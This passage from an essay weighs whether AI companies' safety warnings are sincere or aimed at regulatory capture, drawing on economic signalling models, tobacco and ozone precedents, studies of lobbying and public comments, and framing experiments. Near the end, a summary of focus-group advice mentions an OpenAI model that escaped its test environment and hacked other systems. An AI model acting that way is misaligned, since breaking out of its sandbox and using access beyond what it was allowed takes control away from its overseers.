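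A developer may also want regulation for a reason that harms none of its competitors. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a company that builds a general-purpose AI and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. They share the revenue, and each can invest in safety. In the model, suitable safety standards for both sides make the product safer and better-performing than it would be without regulation, because each side can rely on the other to do its part. Weak rules for the specialists alone can make the product less safe. A developer that understood this might ask for rules that bind itself as well as its partners.

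### Bootleggers and Baptists

Few companies openly ask a legislature to raise their rivals' costs. They need a more acceptable reason, and somebody else may already be offering one. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle recalls joining a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to complain about costly rules, but found that some were afraid he would get rid of them.

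He explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other. In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he added that politicians need both groups, because the Baptists give them a reason they can state in public and the bootleggers give them money.

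The later article also suggests how to spot a bootlegger. Unlike Baptists, who care about the principle of a rule, bootleggers care about its details. A bootlegger would oppose a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because he would lose his customers. Yandle looked for rules that require a particular technology, set stricter standards for new plants than for old ones, or exempt whatever is already operating. The US Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if it burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, because their western competitors' cleaner coal had lost much of its advantage.

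An AI law could have similar details. Dickinson (2026) says in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology companies often promote standards that match what they already do and call them "best practices". Competitors with fewer resources or a different kind of product then struggle to comply. Makers of open-weight models, for example, would struggle to comply with a law that required every developer to monitor its users. Another such detail would be a rule that left existing models on sale but required approval for new ones.

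Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI startups, applied Yandle's terms to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a cartel of approved companies from startups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and says that the banking reforms after the 2008 crisis left the biggest banks bigger. He also suspects that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to criticise AI.

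If being paid is enough to make someone a bootlegger, Andreessen is one too, since his firm stands to gain from light regulation. His side also has its Baptists, who believe that AI will cure diseases and that governments should leave people free to build it. Yandle's theory can describe a coalition against a rule as well as one for it. The theory also does not imply that the Baptists are mistaken, since alcohol harms people however much money bootleggers make from Sunday closing laws.

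The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the theory to AI more carefully. It accepts that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and that people in the industry may share their concerns, but it expects the rules to favour established firms because the cost of complying falls most heavily on small ones. It is more suspicious of the companies, arguing that established developers facing strong competition have good reason to seek burdensome rules and can use the advocates' concerns as cover. But it gives no example of an AI company that has done this. The institute would rather leave safety rules to private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standards organisations. But a standards organisation that relied on the leading developers for money and expertise could favour them as easily as a government agency could.

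Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) makes the most direct case that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. It argues for caution, describes the injustices that captured rules could create, and criticises several proposals for preventing them. According to Dickinson, Metcalf gives three reasons for the industry's vulnerability: AI changes quickly, the companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. An official who cannot judge a safety test has to ask someone who can, often a current or former employee of a developer, and has to ask again if the test is out of date a year later.

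These are reasons to expect capture, not evidence that it has happened. Ball agrees that capture can grow out of ordinary contact between officials and the firms they regulate, without corruption. But he observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. He is at least as worried that other groups, including lawyers, teachers and the healthcare industry, might use an AI regulator to protect their work from AI. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, written during Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, noted that some challengers were also asking for government intervention. They would be acting against their own interests if regulation helped only the biggest companies.

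### What words can reveal

Legislators who suspect that a company would gain from a rule would like to know whether it also believes its own warnings. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, analysed why it is hard to find out by asking. In their model, a speaker has information that a listener needs to make a decision. The speaker faces no penalty for lying, and the listener cannot check what the speaker says. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Crawford and Sobel proved that cheap talk can be informative when the two people want similar things, but that it becomes vaguer as their interests diverge and eventually conveys no information.

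Suppose the danger of a model lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows the figure. The legislature wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants a rule 0.1 stricter, because that would hurt its rivals. If the legislature believed any figure it heard, a company that knew the danger was 0.5 would report 0.6. The legislature can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe an exact figure.

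The company can still say "low" or "high" and be believed, provided the line between them is at 0.3. When the legislature hears "low", it concludes that the danger is between 0 and 0.3 and sets the rule in the middle, at 0.15. When it hears "high", it sets the rule at 0.65. A company that knows the danger is 0.2 would like a rule of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". The line has to be at 0.3 because a company that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65.

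If the company wanted a rule stricter by 0.25 or more, it would say "high" however small the danger was, and the legislature would learn nothing. The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a company or investor who wants weak rules and says the danger is low.

### What actions can reveal

An action can be more convincing than words if it is harder for a liar to take than for an honest person. Michael Spence explained this in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using a model in which employers cannot tell productive workers from unproductive ones. A productive worker is worth a wage of 2 and an unproductive one a wage of 1. Each unit of education takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for an unproductive worker, and half that for a productive one. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with 1.5 units of education, productive workers will get the education, because effort worth 0.75 raises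 their wage by 1. Unproductive workers won't, because they would need effort worth 1.5 for the same raise. Employers can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught nothing useful.

Economists call such an act a costly signal. The cost, however large it is, must differ between the people the listener wants to tell apart. A pause in training costs any AI company money, but a company that fears a disaster also values the lower chance of one, so it loses less overall than a bluffing company would.

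In an invented example, 100 companies are purely sincere and 100 are purely strategic. A warning is given by 90 of the sincere companies and 80 of the strategic ones. Of the 170 companies that give a warning, 90 are sincere, so a warning raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to about 53%.

Now suppose that 50 of the sincere companies choose a costly pause, but only 10 of the strategic ones do. Of the 60 that pause, 50 are sincere, or 83%. Not pausing is evidence against sincerity, since only 50 of the 140 companies that carry on are sincere, or 36%. Someone who began by thinking that only a fifth of the companies were sincere would put the chance that a company is sincere at 22% after a warning and 56% after a pause.

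Repeating a warning adds little evidence about a company's motives, because a company that has warned once, for whatever reason, will probably do so again. An early warning may be stronger evidence than a recent one. Amodei had little to gain commercially from discussing superintelligence in 2013, so someone acting strategically would have been much less likely to do it.

The example assumes that every company is either sincere or strategic, but many are probably both. If we add 100 companies that believe in the danger and also want an advantage, and 50 of them pause, then 110 of the 300 companies pause. Of these 110, 100 believe in the danger (91%) and 60 want an advantage (55%), compared with 67% for each among all 300. A pause is therefore strong evidence that a company believes in the danger, but only weak evidence that it has no other motive.

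A sincere belief can grow out of self-interest. An executive who sells closed models will hear many arguments that open-weight models are dangerous and has a motive to find them persuasive. An investor in startups may find it just as easy to believe that the danger is imaginary. Neither is lying, and either might make real sacrifices for his belief. Such sacrifices show how firmly someone holds a belief, but not whether he would hold it if he worked somewhere else.

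Companies may also recover what they lose by sending a signal. If a pause makes customers, investors and potential employees trust a company more, strategic companies have a reason to pause too. Suppose that 40 of them now do so instead of 10. Then 50 of the 90 companies that pause (56%) are sincere, and the pause is only slightly more informative than the warning was. Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, described such a reward when he said that investors and chipmakers favour the firms that look safest. Judging a real pause therefore requires estimating both what the company lost and what it could expect to get back.

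### Cigarettes and the ozone layer

Companies in other industries have supported the regulation of their own dangerous products. In June 2009 President Obama signed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the FDA power over cigarettes. Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States and had supported such a law for years, alongside the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other health groups. Its main rivals, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and opponents nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

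The rivals argued that the law would protect Philip Morris's market share, because limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win over Marlboro smokers. New cigarettes would need the FDA's permission, while those on sale by February 2007 could stay on the market without it, the sort of detail Yandle looks for. Congress also forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether.

Philip Morris's internal documents are better evidence of its motives than the benefits it stood to gain. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied these documents, which lawsuits had made public, for a 2005 article in *Tobacco Control*. They concluded that the company wanted regulation in order to look legitimate and responsible and to improve its position in court. A study of market shares alone would not show that it was at least partly seeking a better reputation.

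The law may not have protected the company as much as its rivals feared. Philip Morris had about half the market both before the law and ten years after it, while total cigarette sales were falling. The first new cigarettes that the FDA allowed under the law's main procedure, in 2013, were made by a rival, Lorillard. Health groups had supported the law for reasons unrelated to Philip Morris's interests, and the company's motives did not change how deadly smoking was. There is strong evidence that the company acted strategically but only weak evidence that the public lost by it.

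The motives of DuPont, an American chemical company, are harder to judge. It was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the science and opposed restrictions for about a decade, though it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. In 1986, the year after British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, it announced its support for international limits. The next year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFCs before the end of the century.

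James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argued that the limits suited DuPont commercially. CFCs were cheap, many companies made them and profits were low. Substitutes would sell for more, and DuPont was well placed to develop them, but customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs were available. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), disputes the common story that DuPont had substitutes ready when it changed its position. Even if Maxwell and Briscoe are right that DuPont stood to profit, the danger was real, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering because countries stopped making CFCs.

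DuPont's conduct in March 1988 gives a better clue to its motives. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out production. The profits it could expect from substitutes cannot have changed much in twenty days, so they don't explain the timing. The new evidence might explain it, as might fear of blame and lawsuits once that evidence was public.

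A company that benefits from a rule had a reason to want it, but may not have acted for that reason. Almost any law with fixed costs favours the largest firms, whether or not they are sincere, so finding this benefit in an AI law is only slight evidence that their warnings were strategic. Better evidence comes from cases where profit and safety conflict. It is hard to see a strategic motive when a company supports a rule it expects to lose money from, unless it hopes to recover the loss in some other way. It is also hard to believe that a company is sincere if it demands strict rules in public while lobbying privately for weaker ones.

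## Interviews and text analyses of influence on AI policy

It is easy to see that AI companies meet officials, publish safety policies and warn of danger, but harder to tell which of these activities influence policy and whether the companies are pushing for more regulation or less. Since 2024, researchers have tried to find out by interviewing policy experts and analysing news articles, public comments and government reports. Most of the attempts at influence they describe were meant to prevent or weaken rules rather than to obtain them.

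### What policy experts saw in 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews with experts about how companies influence American policy on general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei, a fellow at the research organisation RAND, conducted the interviews online in January and February 2024, and each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. He interviewed a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, six people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four at European and British think tanks. One interview was with a group. He did not approach anyone who worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

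Wei showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of his co-authors then sorted the transcripts independently. They report close agreement but give no figure.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | An example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the AI race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
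| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories that cannot afford enough computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to admired chief executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | An investment firm's promise to fund candidates who shared its views |

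These numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The experts may also have mentioned some channels only because they were on Wei's list.

Agenda-setting comes closest to the claim that whoever defines a risk influences the response. But most of the experts' examples did not involve warnings. The experts described companies arguing that safety conflicts with innovation, or that open-source models drive economic growth. One expert said that executives who oppose regulation like to present engineers as people who understand AI too well to fear it.

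A few examples resemble safety framing. Companies ran workshops for officials on which harms mattered most. They also published voluntary safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and one think-tank executive thought these policies were setting the agenda for regulation.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of them doubted it. One said that AI developers had not yet succeeded commercially, so they were not trying to protect themselves this way. That is out of date now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The other said that training runs costing a billion dollars already kept competitors out. That still holds for companies that want to build a frontier model, but not for the businesses running small custom models that Sacks says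 he wants to protect.

Two of the experts, both judging from outside the companies, also disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. A policy analyst thought some companies might sincerely believe that public safety should come first. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted the law to require what they already did, so that only their competitors would have to spend more.

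Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy had been captured. They would have struggled to agree on a test for capture, since they named 14 goals for regulation and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of capture claims that seem to serve the speaker's interests, including claims by Andreessen and LeCun.

The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was then enforcing rules written for general-purpose AI, and experts might answer differently today.

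### Arguments in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in June 2026, analysed 100 news articles. The researchers drew 25 at random from a collection they had built by sharing articles about AI regulation with each other. The other 75 came from Reuters and appeared around three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025.

Two people read each article, looking for 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, political donations, sponsored research and disregard for existing laws. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This left 249 instances across all but 11 of the articles.

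The readers also found arguments justifying the industry's actions in 49 articles and grouped them into 11 kinds. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of losing the AI race, ranked third, and appeals to economic competitiveness (12) ranked fourth.

None of the 11 arguments is that AI is dangerous and so needs strict control. The closest is the argument for self-regulation, that AI needs rules but the companies should write them. If companies influenced policy mainly by frightening legislators, fear of AI should have been among the most common arguments. Instead, the most common were the ones that Sacks and other opponents of regulation use. This is evidence against safety warnings being the main route to regulatory capture, though they could still be one of several.

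However, the evidence is weaker than it looks. Birhane and colleagues selected Reuters articles partly by searching headlines for terms including "OpenAI", "summit" and "regulat" (to catch words such as "regulation"), but not "safety", "risk" or "Anthropic". Their list of mechanisms of influence included playing down risks but not exaggerating them, so the people reading the articles may have been less alert to warnings. The articles also stop in March 2025, before Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering.

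A sample of news articles cannot measure how common capture is, either. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers collected themselves but in only 3% of those from Reuters. The difference came from how journalists and then the researchers chose what to include. Journalists may never report that a company got its way in a private meeting, but they can write dozens of articles about one public quarrel.

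An article about lobbying does not show that the lobbying worked or that it harmed the public, so few of the 249 instances would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture, but they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which goes further than their method supports.

### Safety measures as a way to avoid regulation

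Sacks thinks companies talk about safety to obtain regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue nearly the opposite, that companies can use protective technologies, and the language of safety and privacy that goes with them, to escape regulation. Following the legal scholar Tim Wu, they distinguish between a company avoiding a law, by arranging its activities so that the law doesn't apply, and trying to change the law in its favour.

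Their clearest example of avoidance is a 2018 deal between Google and MasterCard, which worked roughly like this:

1. Google had records of people's activity online, and MasterCard had records of what people bought in shops. By combining them, Google could find out whether online advertisements led to purchases.
2. Privacy laws restrict what companies can do with information that identifies a person, so openly exchanging the records would have been legally risky.
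3. The companies encrypted the records and compared them using private set intersection, a technique that finds the matches between two lists without revealing the rest of either list.
4. Google learned whether its advertisements were working, and neither company had to hand over its full records.
5. Google said the encryption prevented it and its partners from seeing identifiable information about each other's users. A company can then argue that it is not sharing personal information and that privacy laws don't apply.

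The encryption may well have protected shoppers from having their records exposed, and Yew and Judge do not claim that it failed. But it did not stop a company from using shoppers' purchases to get better at influencing what they buy. People also want privacy laws to prevent that kind of use.

An example closer to warnings about superintelligence concerns evaluations, the tests that developers use to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Several developers have promised to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level in these tests. They describe the tests as rigorous when explaining why the public can rely on such promises, but when legislators propose binding rules, they point out that the science is young. In a 2024 letter about an earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, Amodei called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early."

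The companies also pay for research to improve the tests. Yew and Judge think this makes the voluntary system look more credible and delays legislation that would replace it. But a sincere company could take the same position, because a test may be good enough to guide a cautious developer this year and still be unsuitable for a statute that will last ten years.

A company that talks about safety to obtain regulation would be expected to ask lawmakers for licences, compulsory tests and other requirements that competitors would struggle to meet, while one that does so to avoid regulation would ask for voluntary standards, exemptions and more time. Google's 2021 comments on the European Union's draft AI Act fit the second pattern. Google wanted the law to prioritise privacy technologies, and said that using them would make it difficult to comply with the draft's dataset requirements. It also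 wanted open-source software left out of the law. The final act exempted many open-source systems but did not explicitly exempt privacy technologies.

Anthropic's requests have changed over time. In 2024 Amodei warned against prescriptive legislation, in 2025 the company supported a transparency law, and by late 2026 he was proposing that the government should be able to halt training. Critics who call every one of these requests an attempt at regulatory capture are making a claim that no request could disprove. To make it testable, they have to say in advance what a company with honest motives would have asked for.

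A company might also support light binding rules to prevent stricter ones, which is close to what Kokotajlo suspects. To detect this, a researcher would have to compare each of the company's requests with the other proposals legislators were considering at the time, and with what the company was saying in private. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that favour AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

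Yew and Judge chose examples to illustrate an idea rather than taking a sample, so they can show how a company could use a safety measure to weaken regulation, but not how often companies do so or whether it works.

### What officials read and write

According to the theory of information capture, companies can gain influence by supplying more technical material than officials can check or other groups can match. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments to US agencies. When an agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before deciding.

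The researchers collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, excluding mass mailings and comments shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments the researchers had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about four-fifths of what it extracted was correct.

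Businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. In comments of equal length, trade associations, governments, civil society groups and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources about three times as often, so companies may be leaving the legal arguments to them.

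Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 of 779 commenters accounted for 55% of these citations. Of the 38, 13 were civil society groups, 10 were businesses, 9 were universities and 6 were trade associations. If repeatedly presenting your own research to officials can capture them, civil society groups and universities can do it as well as businesses.

These results are evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm officials with documents, at least in public comments. Only one of the experts Wei interviewed raised that possibility. Nine complained that companies manage information, mostly by withholding it, and counting citations can't show what a company left out. A developer can also describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials who can't repeat the tests must decide whether to trust the description.

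Tran and colleagues did not record what the commenters asked for or measure whether officials did it. They do mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time, so officials may acknowledge a company's comment without acting on it.

Reports by state officials give some idea of whether warnings about AI have influenced the officials' concerns. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. For each of nine areas, such as health and education, the researchers gave a report no points if it ignored the benefits of AI, one if it mentioned them briefly and two if it discussed them in depth, and they scored risks the same way. Benefits scored higher,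 with 30 points out of a possible 36 for government services, compared with 21 for risks. No report mentioned any risks in agriculture.

They also compared the reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic. Of those documents, 48% discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values, but none of the state reports did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57% of the documents and 13% of the reports. The gap was much smaller for discrimination and toxic content, which appeared in 70% of the documents and 61% of the reports.

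These committees would probably have mentioned superintelligence if warnings about it had dominated the agenda. The reports also give little support to Gebru and Whittaker's fear that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, since the committees often discussed discrimination and never discussed loss of control. Enthusiasm for AI's benefits seems more likely to distract from those harms.

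The omissions may have other explanations. Several committees were assigned to study how their own state government could use AI, which would not naturally lead them to superintelligence. Some reports summarised talks by outside speakers, so the choice of speakers may have affected which risks they covered. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the repository draws on documents written to list risks. A state can also legislate on a subject that its report left out. California published its report in 2023 and passed Senate Bill 53, which applies to frontier developers, in 2025.

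### Influence that leaves no trace

Interviews and texts can reveal which channels companies use, what arguments they make and who has access to officials. They are much less useful for working out what policy would have been without the companies' influence. Suppose a senator proposes a weak AI bill a month after dinner with a chief executive. The executive may have persuaded her, or he may have invited her because she already disliked regulation. An aide's recollections, a news report and the text of the bill could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to see what she was drafting before the dinner, or find similar senators who did not attend one.

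The executive's motives are just as hard to determine. None of the researchers studying AI policy had access to internal documents like those that revealed Philip Morris's reasons for supporting tobacco regulation.

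## Experiments on how risk framing changes opinions and legislators' attention

Researchers can estimate what people would have thought without a warning by choosing at random who receives one. They can't learn this from interviews or documents. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in every other way, so the warning is the likely cause of any difference in their opinions. Researchers have used this method to test whether descriptions of AI change what the public worries about, what legislators' offices read and which policies people support. Most of the effects were small, and people's beliefs about AI changed more easily than their choice of policy.

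### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

Gebru, Whittaker and others argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim on 10,800 people in three experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The participants were American, except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

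The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present dangers, a third read about AI's benefits, and the last read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant it would be.

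The table gives the estimated effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31 |
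| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| AI's ability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The only sign of this was the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June's larger sample. In February, the extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing present harms as well. Participants considered present harms more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

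This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that people have a fixed capacity for worry and use it on extinction instead of other risks. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read five headlines once and answered immediately.

### Time on the agenda

Even if a person can rate every danger as serious, a legislative committee doesn't have time to consider them all at once. Critics of the companies can therefore accept the Zurich result and still say that extinction talk distracts institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, takes this position. It counts the experiments as evidence against the claim that such talk distracts individuals, but says they leave open what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

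Warnings about superintelligence could draw legislators' attention away from the present harms of AI, or they could increase the attention given to AI overall. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, all about present harms. After a series of warnings, it might give four of them to superintelligence, leaving six for present harms. Or it might hold fifteen hearings, with five on superintelligence and still ten on present harms. Newspapers face a similar choice with their reporters and front pages. To find out which happens, a researcher would have to count hearings, articles and grants on both subjects before and after a prominent warning.

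*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, breaks the distraction argument into premises and finds several doubtful. One is that talk of extinction caused the hype and investment around AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made people worry about how fast AI was developing. The analysis still accepts that a warning could distract people if it was very abstract, dealt only with systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly played down current harms. Critics could check a particular speech for these features instead of objecting to the whole subject.

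### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023) came closer to measuring legislators' attention in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. The emails also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics.

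According to an account of the experiment in The Living Library, one story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to read more, registered for a webinar, or attended it.

Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories by 34%. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were as effective as expert information, even on a technical subject. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email (an invented figure), about 128 would have engaged with expert information and 134 with a story.

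Offices were as interested in the ethics frame as in the competition frame, which counts against the idea that legislators' attention depends on how AI is described. But the same amount of attention can lead to different laws. A legislator who reads about Williams may consider limiting police use of facial recognition, while one who reads about China may consider subsidies for American developers. Clicks and webinar attendance don't show whether this happened. Also, neither frame was about extinction.

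The experiment also can't show whether the sender mattered, because all the emails came from the same think tank. An office might be quicker to open a message from Anthropic, or more suspicious of it. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy were more responsive to both stories and expert information. This suggests that whoever explains a new technology first may have an advantage, though the Schiffs did not test that directly.

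Stories may raise concern about some AI dangers more easily than others. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, in which stories about identifiable victims raised concern about AI more than statistical ones did. Campaigners can name victims of discrimination and wrongful arrest, but superintelligence has none so far, so anyone warning about it has to rely on imagined victims or on the authority of experts.

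### Which warnings make people act

Public worry puts little pressure on a legislature unless people act on it, for example by voting, writing letters or signing petitions. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a preregistered trial (one whose plan the researchers record in advance) with 3,467 British adults. The trial measured how willing participants were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

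The scale appears to be relative, since the most mobilising harm scored exactly 100. If so, the score of 14 means that a warning of extinction mobilised people far less than one about the environment, not that 14% of people would act on it. The extinction warning could still have had some effect. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

American results are similar. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a pool of 18. They asked which message was most likely, and which least likely, to make them take an action such as signing a petition. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The method measures which messages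 people prefer, and people may be poor judges of what would move them.

People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey experiment on AI and jobs that offered 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians a choice of petitions. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did.

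Much of this research is meant to help people choose the frame that will have the effect they want. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could use immediately. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy organisations, think AI could cause a catastrophe but advise campaigners to talk to the public about jobs and children. They hope this will create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks.

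Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a similar order after focus groups in July and August. It advises speakers to begin with problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then discuss the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and leave catastrophe until last.

Campaigners who follow this advice are choosing their words strategically, as Sacks accuses Anthropic of doing. They may still believe everything they say, since someone who fears extinction can also worry about children. But their public framing won't reliably show what worries them most.

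The results also make it less plausible that companies warn about extinction to frighten the public into demanding regulation, since warnings about jobs or children would work better. In Britain, criticism of the industry itself might work better still. According to *UK Compass*, reining in the power of technology billionaires was the only frame tested that united Green and Reform voters behind AI regulation. But Amodei has warned about jobs as well as extinction, so he has also used the more effective message. And a company may care more about officials, investors or future employees than about the general public.

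Small, receptive audiences can respond strongly to warnings of extinction. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Attendees gave higher estimates of the danger after the event than before it, and considered it a higher priority. This is weak evidence, because the audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Nate Soares co-wrote the book.

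### From a frame to a particular rule

The influence claim also requires that people who accept a description of the danger become more likely to favour the remedy that goes with it, such as licences for frontier models or audits for discrimination. In May 2024 Hoes and Gilardi asked participants about their support for AI governance and policies, but their article gives no results for that question. Their data are public, so another researcher could analyse the answers.

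The experiment by Battiston and colleagues is a closer test, though it concerned jobs rather than extinction. In late 2024, they showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI. A pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. An optimistic version predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two, and a control group read no statement.

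In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had much less effect on which policy people wanted. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating or breaking up big technology companies, for redistribution and for education, by similar amounts.

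There were two exceptions. Readers of the pessimistic statement supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did. The optimistic and balanced statements raised support for tax credits for innovation by 3.3 and 3.6 points. Both effects would be expected if the influence claim were true, but each statement also promised a kind of policy, so the experiment can't show whether the description or the promised policy caused them. Battiston and colleagues also cite a study in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. A threat to someone's own job may therefore affect their policy preferences more than a general statement does.

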